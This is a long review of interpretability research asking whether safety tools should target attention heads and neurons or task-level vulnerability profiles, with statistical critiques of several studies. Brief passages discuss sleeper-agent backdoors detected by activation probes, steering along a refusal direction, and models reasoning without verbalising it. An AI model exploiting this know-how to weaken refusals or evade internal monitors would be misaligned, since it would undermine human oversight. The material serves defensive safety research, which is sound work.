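# Should interpretability-based safety tools target model components or task-level vulnerability profiles?

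## What could transfer from one model to another?

Mechanistic interpretability research explains what a neural network does by examining its internal computations. In language models, it has identified parts that matter for particular behaviours and produced methods that use those parts to detect or change the behaviours. Safety researchers want such methods because a model's written output may become a weaker guide to its reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found one of its newer models much better than earlier ones at solving problems without putting the reasoning into words. Lindsey argues that this makes monitors of internal activity more urgent.

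Most interpretability findings come from one model at a time, usually an open model, whose weights anyone can download and inspect. Many of the most capable models are closed, so only the developer can see their weights and internal activity, and everyone else sees only inputs and outputs. In *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) define universality as the extent to which similar internal structures form in different models. They point out that without universality, researchers would need a separate effort for every model and every task.

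### Heads, neurons and the residual stream

Current language models are nearly all transformers, networks that pass text through a stack of layers. Given the prompt "The capital city of France is", a capable model continues with "Paris". The model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and thousands in a large one. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector. The running total, called the residual stream, equals the starting vector plus everything that earlier parts of the network have added at any given depth. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats this property as central to the field because it lets researchers split the computation into separate contributions. The numbers computed during a particular run are the model's activations. Its weights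 stay the same from one prompt to the next.

An attention head moves information from one token to another. In the example, a head working at the final token "is" might copy the country from the token "France". Each layer has many heads, which add their outputs to the stream independently, as Elhage and colleagues explained in 2021 in Anthropic's article series, the Transformer Circuits Thread. Neurons belong to the other half of a layer, the multi-layer perceptron, which processes each token separately. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the stream, scaled by how strongly the neuron fires. One that fires on "France" might add a vector that makes "Paris" more likely. Heads and neurons are both components, discrete parts of a network that a researcher can switch off.

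### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation means removing a component's contribution to see which behaviours get worse. A researcher runs the France prompt again but replaces one head's output with zeros, or with its average over many prompts. If the model no longer favours "Paris", that head was needed for the answer.

The value used to replace a head's output affects the result. Rai and colleagues warn that zeros and averages can both put the network into a state that never occurred in training. For instance, if a head's normal outputs all lay on a circle, their average would sit at the centre, where no normal output falls. Some of the lost accuracy would then come from the abnormal value rather than the head's absence. Removing almost any set of heads also does some harm, so *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* (2026) ablates the same number of randomly chosen heads in each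 layer for comparison, and counts only the loss beyond that baseline as the effect of the heads under study.

Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another run. The researcher records a head's activation on the France prompt, then runs "The capital city of Italy is" and inserts the recorded value at the same head. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the head carries information about the country and the model uses it. Unlike ablation, which tests whether a behaviour needs the component, this kind of patching tests how far the component alone can restore the behaviour.

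### Directions, steering and probes

Researchers often find that a concept corresponds to a direction, a vector in the space of possible activations, rather than to any one component. To look for a France direction, one could average the activations over many prompts about France and subtract the average over matching prompts about Italy. How far a new activation extends along this vector measures how strongly "France" is present. Adding a multiple of the vector while the model runs is called steering. On the Italy prompt, steering with this vector should push the answer towards "Paris".

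The same method produces a safety tool when one set contains prompts that a model refuses and the other contains prompts that it answers. Arditi and colleagues built a refusal direction this way in 2024. Barez and colleagues describe that work and add that a direction that steers well may be only one of several ways a model represents refusal.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from activations. Given enough activations labelled "about France" or "not about France", it learns to label new ones. The simplest kind, a linear probe, takes a weighted sum of the activations, so its weights form a direction. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, though the model may not use it. That can be enough for an alarm. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger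 appears in the prompt. MacDiarmid's team built a detector from the difference between activations on "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. It separated triggered from normal prompts with an AUROC above 99 percent, although the examples used to build it contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. Because AUROC measures only the ordering of scores, a detector can keep a high AUROC in a new model and still need a new alarm threshold.

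### Position and functional role

"Component identity" can mean a component's position in the model, such as "layer 12, head 7", or its functional role, such as "a head that copies from the context", and the two are easy to confuse.

A component's address in one model does not tell you where to find its counterpart in a separately trained model. Models differ in how many layers and heads they have, and even two models of identical shape have no common numbering. A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, and the order of a sum doesn't matter, so shuffling the heads within a layer, along with their weights, leaves the network's behaviour exactly the same. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) lists this among many changes to a transformer's weights that preserve its function. Which head ends up as number 7 depends on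 chance during training. *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations* (2024) therefore pairs up the heads of two models, by correlating their activations, before combining the weights.

Closely related models are an exception, because fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) seems to leave attention heads roughly where they were. *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads* (2024) matches heads by number across versions of one model fine-tuned on different data, and reports that this works.

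The problem is harder for directions. Li and Shen show that rotating every vector in the residual stream, and adjusting the weights that read from and write to it, also leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. The numbers that make up a refusal direction are therefore arbitrary. Copied into an unrelated model, they would give a meaningless vector, or no usable vector if the two streams differ in width. Neurons can be reordered without changing the model's behaviour, but they can't be rotated in this way because the network applies a nonlinear function to each one separately.

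Functional roles can transfer despite all of this. For example, an induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and promotes whatever came after it, and a retrieval head copies facts out of a long text. Researchers can run the same test for retrieval heads in any open model, though the list of addresses will differ for each one. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) reports that masking the top 50 such heads, about 5 percent of the total, lowered every tested model's score below 50 on finding one sentence hidden in a long document. But a role depends on the test that defines it. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) compares two tests for retrieval heads in a single Llama model, and the two top-32 lists share only 8 heads.

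### Three things a safety tool could rest on

A safety tool could monitor or adjust the components, such as heads or neurons, that carry a behaviour. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested single neurons as detectors of harmful text in open models. The neurons generally beat keyword search but usually fell short of classifiers trained on labelled examples. A user cannot reuse the same list of heads or neurons in a new model, but can run the same test to find the ones that play the same role and attach the tool to them. This requires white-box access, which is permission to read, and sometimes change, a model's activations.

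A carried tool is a direction or probe built in a source model and applied to a target model without labels from the target. Examples of a new model deceiving its users or sabotaging a task are hard to collect, and a carried probe would let a developer start monitoring without waiting for them. The tool still needs the target's activations and a way to handle the mismatch between the two models' coordinates. The natural measure of transfer is recovery, the share of the effect of the target's own tool that the carried tool reproduces. If a direction found in the target raised refusals by 50 percentage points and the carried direction raised them by 40, recovery would be 80 percent.

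The remaining candidate, a task-level vulnerability profile, describes a model's behaviour instead of its internal parts. It lists how much each task or behaviour suffers when someone damages the model or removes a mechanism from it. Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues proposed the idea in *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks* after removing retrieval heads from three open models. If profiles agree across model families (each family being one developer's models with a common architecture and training practice), a profile measured in open models predicts which abilities of a new model will fail first. An outside tester without access to the new model's internals could use that prediction to decide what to test hardest. However, the profile provides neither a detector nor a component to steer. It also describes the effects of deliberate damage, which ordinary users never inflict, so its value for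 safety depends on whether that damage is linked to the failures that occur in use.

These candidates require different degrees of universality. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak form, in which models converge on similar algorithms but encode them differently, from a strong form, in which the internal representations themselves converge. They judge the evidence to be better for the weak form. Finding components in another model by their role requires roughly the weak form, while transferring a direction requires something closer to the strong form, at least up to a change of coordinates. Shared vulnerability profiles may require neither, since two models could solve a task by different means and both be fragile on it because the task is hard.

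### An invented example

The following numbers are made up. A researcher finds the attention heads that matter most for looking up facts in each of two models, removes them, and records how many percentage points of accuracy each model loses on three tasks.

| Task (invented) | Loss in model A | Loss in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Find a date | 60 | 50 |
| Find a company's name | 20 | 25 |
| Find a city | 5 | 10 |

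The heads sit in different layers of the two models and have different numbers, so comparing them by position shows no overlap. The models' profiles, however, look almost the same, with a correlation of about 0.99. Correlation measures how closely two lists rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Studies often report its square, R², which is the share of the variation in one list that a straight line drawn from the other accounts for, and here it is also about 0.99. Squaring removes the sign, so correlations of 0.6 and −0.6 both give an R² of 0.36, even though a negative correlation means that the tasks that suffer most in one model tend to suffer least in the other.

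The tool-builder may conclude that, on these tasks, the damage to model A was a good guide to the damage to model B, and that the locations of the heads played no role. That justifies measuring more tasks, but it is a poor basis for a product. Three tasks can fall in only six orders, so two unrelated models would agree on the order one time in six. A correlation at least this far from zero turns up about 7 percent of the time among three pairs of unrelated, normally distributed numbers. The builder also can't check the result by leaving a task out, because two points always lie on a line. A fourth task could undo the pattern. If model A lost 10 points on it and model B lost 55, the correlation would fall to about 0.49 and R² to 0.24.

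A high correlation also doesn't show that the losses are similar in size. If model B had lost 6, 2 and 0.5 points, its losses would correlate perfectly with model A's losses of 60, 20 and 5, yet model B would have barely suffered. The pattern may also have little to do with which heads the researcher removed. Suppose that removing the same number of random heads lowered model A's scores by 50, 15 and 5 points. The chosen heads would then account for an extra loss of only 10, 5 and 0 points, and most of the profile would reflect how sensitive each task is to damage of any kind. That would be enough for a tester who only wants to know which tasks are fragile, but not for a developer who wants to protect a particular mechanism.

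All three tasks consist of looking up facts in a text. Refusing a dangerous request is a different kind of behaviour and may depend on other components. To learn whether refusal is among the first behaviours to fail in both models, researchers would have to include it in the tasks they measure.

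## What did the study of different heads and shared fragile tasks find?

Anand and colleagues ran a real version of the comparison in the invented example, using eight tasks and three open models with 7 to 8 billion weights each. Their study appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. In each task, the model extracts a fact from a 10-K, the annual report that US public companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The researchers asked whether the heads that look up these facts are a separate mechanism for each task, a pool shared across tasks, or an artefact of one particular model.

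### Two ways to find a retrieval head

Wu and colleagues introduced retrieval heads in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*. They hid a sentence in a long unrelated text and asked the model a question it could answer only from that sentence. As a model writes each token of its answer, each head assigns the earlier tokens attention weights that add up to 1. A head counted as copying a token if its largest weight was on that same token in the hidden sentence. The retrieval score is the share of the sentence's tokens that the head copied, so a head that copies 9 tokens out of 10 scores 0.9. The team averaged this score over about 600 trials per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and the sentence at varying depths. They classed heads that averaged above 0.1 as retrieval heads. Only about 3 to 6 percent of heads met this threshold, and 45 to 73 percent scored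 zero.

A head can also help the model find the right passage without copying from it word for word, and the copy test would miss it. Zhang and colleagues, in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, therefore measured how much attention the question pays to the passage that contains the answer:

QRscore(h) = (1/|q|) · Σₜ Σₛ Aₕ(t → s)

Here h is the head, t runs over the tokens of the question, s runs over the tokens of the right passage, Aₕ(t → s) is the attention weight from t to s, and |q| is the number of tokens in the question. If a question has four tokens, and the head puts 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 of their respective attention on the right passage, its score is the average, 0.4. The heads with the highest average scores over many questions are called query-focused retrieval heads, or QR heads. Identifying them requires knowing which passage holds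 the answer but not the answer itself, and was done with as few as 70 questions. In an 8-billion-weight Llama model, removing the top 32 QR heads almost eliminated the model's ability to find a hidden sentence, while removing the top 32 heads by copy score did much less harm.

Both scores measure where a head reads, not what it contributes. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, point out that two heads with identical attention can write entirely different information into the residual stream. They scored heads by how far each one's output pushes the model towards the correct answer, and tested them on questions that share no words with the relevant sentence. In Qwen3-8B, removing the top 50 heads on this score cut the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones from 0.401 to zero, while removing the top 50 by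 copy score left it at 0.292. Gema's team did not test Zhang's QR heads, but the same caution applies to them, because an attention ranking only identifies candidates and it takes an intervention to show whether the model uses them.

### Removing one task's heads and scoring all eight

Anand and colleagues ranked the QR heads for each model and task. They then removed the top K heads for one task, the source, and measured accuracy on all eight tasks, the targets. Repeating this with each task as the source gives a grid of 64 results per model for any given K. Each row shows the damage across the eight targets from removing one source's heads, which the researchers call source disruptivity. Each column shows the damage to one target from removing each source's heads. Summarising the columns gives the model's task-level vulnerability profile.

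Within each model, removing the heads of one task also hurt the others, which favours a shared pool over a separate mechanism for each task. But the eight tasks are similar, since they all extract facts from the same type of document. *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads* covers more varied tasks and reports that retrieval scores for question answering are much less similar to those for finding citations in a set of documents, which suggests that subsets of heads specialise by task. The pool in Anand's study may therefore be specific to extracting facts, with other kinds of task relying on other heads.

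The researchers also used activation patching to check that the QR heads carry the answer. Removing these heads lowers the log-probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. The researchers then inserted head outputs recorded in an undamaged run. Outputs from the QR heads recovered much or nearly all of the lost log-probability, while outputs from the lowest-ranked heads, random heads and other heads in the same layers did not.

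These controls make it unlikely that just any undamaged output would have repaired the model. The strength of the evidence depends on how much the patch covered, which the abstract does not specify. If the patch restored every removed output at every token, the network would repeat the undamaged run exactly, so complete repair would be guaranteed. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) treats this kind of repair as a weaker test than carrying a head's activation into a different prompt.

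### The contrast between heads and tasks

Anand and colleagues tested whether the source tasks whose heads caused the most damage when removed were the same across pairs of models. After controlling for the number of heads removed, agreement was weak, with R² between 0.02 and 0.15. Agreement on which target tasks collapsed was higher, with R² between 0.18 and 0.59. If the correlations are positive, they range from about 0.14 to 0.39 for sources and from about 0.42 to 0.77 for targets.

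Someone who has damaged model A could predict that, of two tasks chosen at random, the one that lost more in A will also lose more in model B. With normally distributed losses, correlations of 0.42 and 0.77 would make this prediction right about 64 and 78 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. A tester who relied on the target profile would therefore still misorder at least one pair of tasks in five. Guesses about which source's heads do more damage would be right about 55 to 63 percent of the time.

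Anand and colleagues conclude that different models extract facts with different populations of heads. The source correlations support this only indirectly, because they compare tasks rather than matching individual heads across models. If the heads for finding dates do the most damage in model A and the heads for finding names do the most in model B, both models could still contain heads that do the same two jobs. One scoring rule did identify heads that mattered in all three models. The study therefore gives no reason to reject a tool that finds heads by their role separately in each model, but it does count against assuming that the most damaging task-specific group in one model will be the most damaging in another.

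The broad spread of damage within each model may help explain the weak source correlations. If all eight tasks draw on one pool of heads, their lists of top heads will mostly overlap, and removing the heads on any list will do similar harm. The small differences that remain would then be mostly noise, which should not correlate between models. Zhang and colleagues' data indicate how much noise to expect. They ranked heads on three separate samples of 128 questions from a single dataset, and any two of the top-64 lists shared 50 to 57 heads, so 7 to 14 heads changed even though the task was the same.

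A fixed list also misses variation from one word to the next. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the copy test at every step of an answer. About 13 of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads passed at an average step, but 238 passed at some point. Masking the heads active at each step did far more harm than masking the same number from a fixed list. The damage from masking a source's top K heads may therefore depend partly on how well a fixed list captures that model's retrieval.

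The choice of detector can also distort comparisons between models. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) explicitly makes no claim about which model shows the larger effect. Under one detector, the effect looked strongest in a Qwen model, but when heads were chosen by copy score, Qwen and Mistral both failed completely. If QRscore identifies the important heads better in some of Anand's models than in others, source disruptivity could agree poorly across models even if their mechanisms are similar.

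### How much eight tasks can show

The abstract does not give the number of data points behind each R², but there is probably one per task, which makes eight. A standard way to estimate the uncertainty in a correlation r is to convert it to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n independent points. With eight points, the standard error is 0.45, so a 95 percent interval extends 0.88 either side of z. A correlation of 0.77 has a z of 1.02, and converting the ends of its interval back to correlations gives a range from 0.14 to 0.96.

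| Agreement between two models | R² | Correlation, if positive | 95% interval with eight points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources, lowest pair | 0.02 | 0.14 | −0.63 to 0.77 |
| Sources, highest pair | 0.15 | 0.39 | −0.44 to 0.86 |
| Targets, lowest pair | 0.18 | 0.42 | −0.40 to 0.87 |
| Targets, highest pair | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.14 to 0.96 |

Only the highest target correlation has an interval that excludes zero. With eight points, R² must exceed about 0.50 to be significant at the 5 percent level. An R² of 0.59 has a p-value of about 0.03, which rises to about 0.08 after a correction for picking the best of three pairs.

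The difference between sources and targets is even less certain. The most favourable comparison, 0.77 against 0.14, gives a p-value of about 0.17 if the two correlations are treated as independent. The weakest target correlation (0.18) is practically the same as the strongest source correlation (0.15). The abstract also doesn't match source figures to target figures, so it is unclear how large the gap was within any one pair of models.

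The regressions may have used more points. If each used all 64 cells of the grid, the intervals for the target correlations would narrow to about 0.64 to 0.85 for the highest pair and 0.20 to 0.61 for the lowest. Those intervals would be too narrow, because the eight results in a column concern the same task, often with many of the same heads removed. The effective number of independent points would be between 8 and 64, probably closer to 8 if the head lists overlap heavily.

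Pooling results from several values of K would add points too, but it could inflate the agreement, since removing more heads hurts most tasks in most models. Anand and colleagues mention controlling for the number of heads when they report the source correlations, but do not state in the abstract whether they did the same for the targets.

The three pairs of models are not independent tests, because each model appears in two of them. One unusual model could therefore lower two of the three figures. The abstract does not name the models, so a reader cannot tell from it whether they come from three families. It also gives no evidence about larger models.

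A similar experiment that did not use company filings offers some support. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) concerns heads that help a model recognise a task from worked examples in the prompt. The researchers used a dataset of film-review sentiment to find the top 3 percent of these heads, then removed them and measured accuracy on six other datasets. In three Llama models, accuracy fell to near zero on three of the six and dropped less on two others. Two Qwen models showed a similar but weaker pattern. In a Yi model, accuracy fell less on one of the datasets where the Llama models had dropped to near zero, and fell heavily on a different one. This too looks like partial agreement, though the comparison is qualitative. Larger studies have tested whether model families lose the same abilities first, but they damaged the models in other ways.

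### Why the same tasks might look fragile

Even if the agreement on targets is real, it could come from how hard the tasks are for an undamaged model. Suppose two models both answer one task correctly 90 percent of the time and another 40 percent of the time, and removing the heads reduces accuracy on both tasks to zero. Each model loses 90 points on one task and 40 on the other. Their profiles agree perfectly, although both abilities were completely destroyed and the losses differ only because accuracy started higher on the easier task.

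Anand and colleagues' abstract doesn't report accuracies from before the ablation or mention adjusting for them. Dividing each loss by the starting accuracy would be a simple check, though the results would be noisy when that accuracy is low. It would be more useful to predict model B's losses from its own starting accuracies, then test whether adding model A's profile improves the prediction. If starting accuracies predict the losses equally well without A's profile, a tester gains nothing by damaging an open model first, because anyone can measure starting accuracy through an ordinary interface.

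As in the invented example, performance on some tasks may also drop no matter which heads are removed. Wu and colleagues masked 100 random heads in a Mistral model, and its score on arithmetic word problems, solved step by step, fell from 45.1 to 21.3. Its score on extracting answers from news articles barely changed. In *HeadMem* (2026), a Llama model's score on a long-text retrieval test fell from 82.5 to 7.1 after the researchers masked the 64 heads that best matched words in the question. Masking 64 random heads instead left an average score of about 51 across ten sets, so a typical random set accounts for roughly 31 of the 75 points lost. Anand and colleagues used random heads as a control in the patching experiment, but the abstract reports no vulnerability profile for random removal, so the same doubt applies to their result.

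Memorization could also produce this agreement. Company filings are public, and models from different developers may have seen many of the same ones in training. A model that already knows a well-known company's headquarters can answer without consulting the document, so removing its retrieval heads would do little harm. With those heads removed, every model would still do well on tasks with memorable answers but fail on tasks that ask for obscure figures. To guard against this, Wu and colleagues checked that models could not answer their questions from prior knowledge and built their question-answering test from recent news. Anand and colleagues do not mention such a check in the abstract.

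The distinction between these causes matters most when the list includes tasks other than looking up facts, because difficulty, sensitivity to random damage and reliance on memory could then each produce a different ranking.

### The step to safety behaviours

Anand and colleagues did not test safety behaviours such as refusing a dangerous request, admitting uncertainty or keeping to an instruction under pressure, so applying their result to safety tools is an inference. That inference assumes that safety behaviours have a shared order of fragility like the one for fact extraction, and that removing a suitable mechanism would reveal it.

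Retrieval heads may be the wrong mechanism for many of these behaviours. When Gema and colleagues removed the heads their method had found, the models could still name the country a city belongs to and do simple sums. Tasks that make little use of a mechanism will show little loss when it is removed, so their place in the profile doesn't show how easily they fail for other reasons. Refusing a one-line request requires no search through a long text, so refusal might survive this ablation but still fail under an adversarial prompt. Retrieval heads seem more likely to matter when a harmful instruction is deep inside a long document, since a model would have to find the passage before it could refuse to follow it.

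## Do the same heads and circuits recur in different models?

Anand and colleagues compared the damage from removing heads but did not match individual heads between models. Other researchers have looked for matching parts, and their answers depend on whether they compare the overall pattern of activity, the jobs that heads do, the kind of head a task relies on, or a head's exact position.

### Induction heads and toy networks

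The induction head is the best-known example of a head that recurs in different models. It relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which adds information about each token to the vector of the token after it. In text containing "Ana Ruiz", the vector for "Ruiz" then includes the information that "Ana" came before it, so the induction head can find "Ruiz" when "Ana" appears again.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, defined induction heads by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens, which a model can't complete from memory. The team followed 34 transformers through training and ran more than 50,000 head ablations. Induction heads formed early in training, at the same point as the models became sharply better at using earlier text to predict later text. Removing the heads greatly reduced this ability in small models,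 but the evidence for large models was mainly correlational.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports the same role in several sizes of Pythia, a series of open models. In every model except the smallest, which has 70 million weights, heads with the induction pattern were over-represented in the core that the model used for every type of input tested. All 25 such heads in the 1.4-billion-weight model were in the core.

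Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, offer a possible reason for this regularity. They proved that when a simplified transformer learns a minimal in-context learning task, its weights stay within a 19-dimensional subspace throughout training. In their experiments, only 3 of those dimensions accounted for the emergence of an induction head. If full-size models behave similarly, training would tend to reach the same mechanism from many starting points.

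Toy networks trained on the same task can still learn different circuits. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks to combine the elements of mathematical groups, as when adding hours on a clock. The networks consistently used one algorithm, and the researchers could describe the whole family of circuits that implement it, but which of those circuits each network learned, and in what order, was arbitrary. Rai and colleagues describe a starker case, in which two networks with different initial weights learned qualitatively different circuits for clock arithmetic. Their survey also cites a finding that only 1 to 5 percent of neurons recur across GPT-2 models trained from different random starts, although some matches may be missed because a neuron can respond to several unrelated things.

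### Similar representations

The loosest comparison ignores components altogether and tests whether two models' activations arrange the same prompts in a similar way. The usual measure is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Suppose both models read the same prompts. Each model's activations form a matrix, X or Y, with one row per prompt and one column per dimension. After subtracting each column's average, researchers compute

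CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. If each model has only one dimension, CKA equals the squared correlation. For instance, if model A gives three prompts the values 1, −1 and 0, and model B gives them 1, 0 and −1, the score is 1²/(2 × 2) = 0.25. Rotating either model's space leaves CKA unchanged, so it can compare models with different coordinates and widths.

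Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, computed CKA for all 91 pairs of 14 open models from eight families, using 800 reasoning problems. They divided each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict, better than chance, whether the model's answer would be correct. Average CKA was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it, and the gap exceeded 0.40 in 89 of the 91 pairs. Usama and Chang infer that findings about how models process their input should generalise across architectures, while findings about late-layer reasoning probably won't.

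The paper's own controls weaken the first half of that inference. Models with random, untrained weights had an average CKA of 0.864 with each other, compared with 0.612 for trained models, so a score near 0.87 can arise from the architecture alone. The second half is also questionable, because a separate analysis in the same paper gives a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274 after the decision point. Higher similarity also did not consistently accompany success. Activations were more alike on problems that most models failed (0.897) than on problems that most solved (0.830), although mathematics showed the reverse.

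CKA also can't show which heads produce an answer. Usama and Chang removed individual heads at three depths in six models and counted how many of 30 correct answers changed. Removing the most influential head changed 43 to 63 percent of answers in the four models they class as using multi-head attention, where each head computes its own keys and values (the vectors that determine what it can find and copy). It changed 20 percent in the two models with grouped-query attention, where several heads share keys and values. This suggests that architecture affects how much a model relies on any one head.

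However, the classification is doubtful. Usama and Chang list Qwen-2.5-3B under multi-head attention, but *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026) states that it uses grouped-query attention. Reclassifying it would add a model with a 43 percent rate to a group that otherwise scored 20 percent. If the same correction applied to the smaller Qwen-2.5-1.5B, grouped-query attention would have the highest rate of all and the pattern would disappear. Usama and Chang also caution that the rates measure a head's general importance, since removing a whole head disrupts much more than the reasoning behind one answer.

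A finer comparison uses sparse autoencoders, small networks that express a layer's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. These entries, called features, often respond to one recognisable concept. *What, Where, and How* (2026) points out that the dictionaries of two models have no built-in correspondence, so researchers must first work out which features match.

In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) ran the same text through two models and paired each feature with the one in the other model whose activity correlated with it most. They dropped pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, and pairs whose features shared no keyword among their five most activating tokens. They then tested whether features close together in one model had counterparts close together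 in the other. In middle layers, the arrangements were much more similar than under random pairing, and groups of features with related meanings, such as emotions, also matched.

This result covers only the features that passed the filters. Lan and colleagues cite earlier work in which a notable share of features appeared in only one autoencoder, and they expect some features to have no counterpart. Their method also requires models that split text into the same tokens, so each of the four model pairs in their main results comes from a single family (Pythia, Gemma or Llama). The result is therefore better evidence that features recur across sizes or versions within a family than across families. The similarity is in how concepts are arranged, which is more relevant to whether directions can transfer between models than to whether heads do.

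### One role, different numbers of heads

Heads in two models can do the same job but divide it differently. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) compared induction in three models that each use about a billion weights per token. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are conventional models trained on different data. OLMoE has 7 billion weights but uses only some of them for each token, and its data and basic architecture resemble OLMo's.

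Xu built 2,000 sequences of filler text in which a random token A appears once, followed by B, and then appears again at the end. A head's selectivity is the attention it gives B divided by the share B would get if the head spread its attention evenly. Xu removed all heads with selectivity above a threshold and counted how often the model still predicted B. The table converts Xu's percentages into numbers of sequences.

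| Model | Correct before | Selectivity threshold | Heads removed | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 20 | 100 | 2 | 1 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 96 | 50 | 4 | 0 |
| Pythia 1B | 81 | 50 | 3 | 5 |
| Pythia 1B | 81 | 30 | 6 | 1 |
| Pythia 1B | 81 | 10 | 11 | 0 |

Xu concludes that OLMo relies on two very selective heads and OLMoE on four, while Pythia distributes the function across six or more. A single threshold would have hidden this difference, because at a threshold of 50 the three models have almost the same number of qualifying heads (three, four and three).

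The counts depend on a task that all three models rarely got right. OLMo's two-head result is based on a loss of only 19 correct answers. Removing random heads also had erratic effects. In OLMoE, removing four random heads from the same layers eliminated 70 of its 96 correct answers, so removing the chosen four did only slightly more damage. Pythia gave between 13 and 721 correct answers across nine random draws matched to its 11-head set, so removing some heads greatly improved its score. On ordinary web text, though, removing OLMoE's four chosen heads lowered accuracy 7.5 times as much as removing random ones, which supports the view that the chosen heads perform induction.

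The relation between previous-token heads and induction heads recurred across models more reliably than the number of each. When Xu removed the eight or nine most selective previous-token heads, induction fell to zero in Pythia and OLMo and to 6 correct sequences in OLMoE. These results from three separately trained models fit the two-step mechanism that Olsson and colleagues described.

Model size doesn't predict the number of induction heads either. In the 160-million-weight Pythia, removing two heads nearly eliminated induction. The 410-million-weight model had 11 heads above a selectivity of 50, and its induction score fell to zero only when all 11 were removed. The 1-billion-weight model, which has a third as many heads overall, had only three above that threshold.

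### One task, different roles

Models that contain the same kinds of head may still rely on different ones for the same task. In the greater-than task, a model reads a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and must continue with a number above 32. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, gave 500 such prompts to the same three models, and each answered 99.6 percent of them correctly.

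For each model, Xu found the five heads that attended most selectively from the end of the prompt to the starting year's last two digits, and replaced their outputs with averages. Pythia's accuracy fell by 69 percentage points. OLMo's fell by less than 1 point, although the gap between its scores for correct and incorrect years shrank from about 5 to 3. OLMoE's fell by 5 points, and by 6 when Xu removed its previous-token heads instead. Removing random heads from the same layers as the chosen five had almost no effect in any model.

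In OLMo, these heads seem to contribute to the answer, but other parts of the network can apparently support it without them. A researcher who had studied only Pythia would have expected them to be essential there too. The ranking within OLMoE is less certain than the contrast with Pythia, because the gap between 6 and 5 points is about seven prompts, and Xu removed eight previous-token heads but only five of the others.

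The models diverged further on indirect-object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should answer "Mary". Removing previous-token heads lowered Pythia's performance by 82 points but improved OLMo's and OLMoE's. For OLMo, the most damaging group to remove was the heads that attend to the repeated name, which researchers believe suppress it as an answer (a loss of 32 points). For OLMoE, it was the heads that attend to the other name, which are usually thought to copy it (a loss of 18 points).

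Xu tested four tasks in three models. Previous-token heads were the most important kind in five of the twelve combinations, which differed mainly in how much damage removing those heads caused. Xu's report that no two combinations had the same most important kind of head with a similar size of effect therefore makes the results sound more varied than they are. The models seem to use the same simple roles but combine them differently. A safety tool that looked for one kind of head by its attention pattern could therefore find it in every model but affect the target behaviour in only some of them.

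### What changes with the training seed

Differences between Pythia and OLMo could come from their data, architecture or training, or from chance. Researchers can measure the effect of chance by training the same architecture on the same data several times and changing only the seed, which sets the random initial weights. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) did this in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* for 26 configurations of small GPT-style models, training 50 copies of each model with 2, 4 or 8 layers and 5 copies of each 12-layer model.

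Their measure of stability compares where heads attend. When a model reads a prompt, each head produces a table of attention weights between tokens. Bali's team took a head from one copy and computed the cosine similarity between its table and that of every head in the same layer of another copy. Cosine similarity is 1 when two tables are proportional and 0 when they have no overlap. The researchers averaged it over 100 prompts, kept the best match in the other copy, and then averaged over all the other copies:

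S(h) = (1/(N − 1)) · Σₙ maxⱼ c(h, j)

Here h is the head, N is the number of copies, n runs over the other copies, j runs over the heads in the same layer of copy n, and c is the average cosine similarity. A head whose best matches in three other copies score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 has a stability of 0.7. The formula uses the best match because head numbers are arbitrary.

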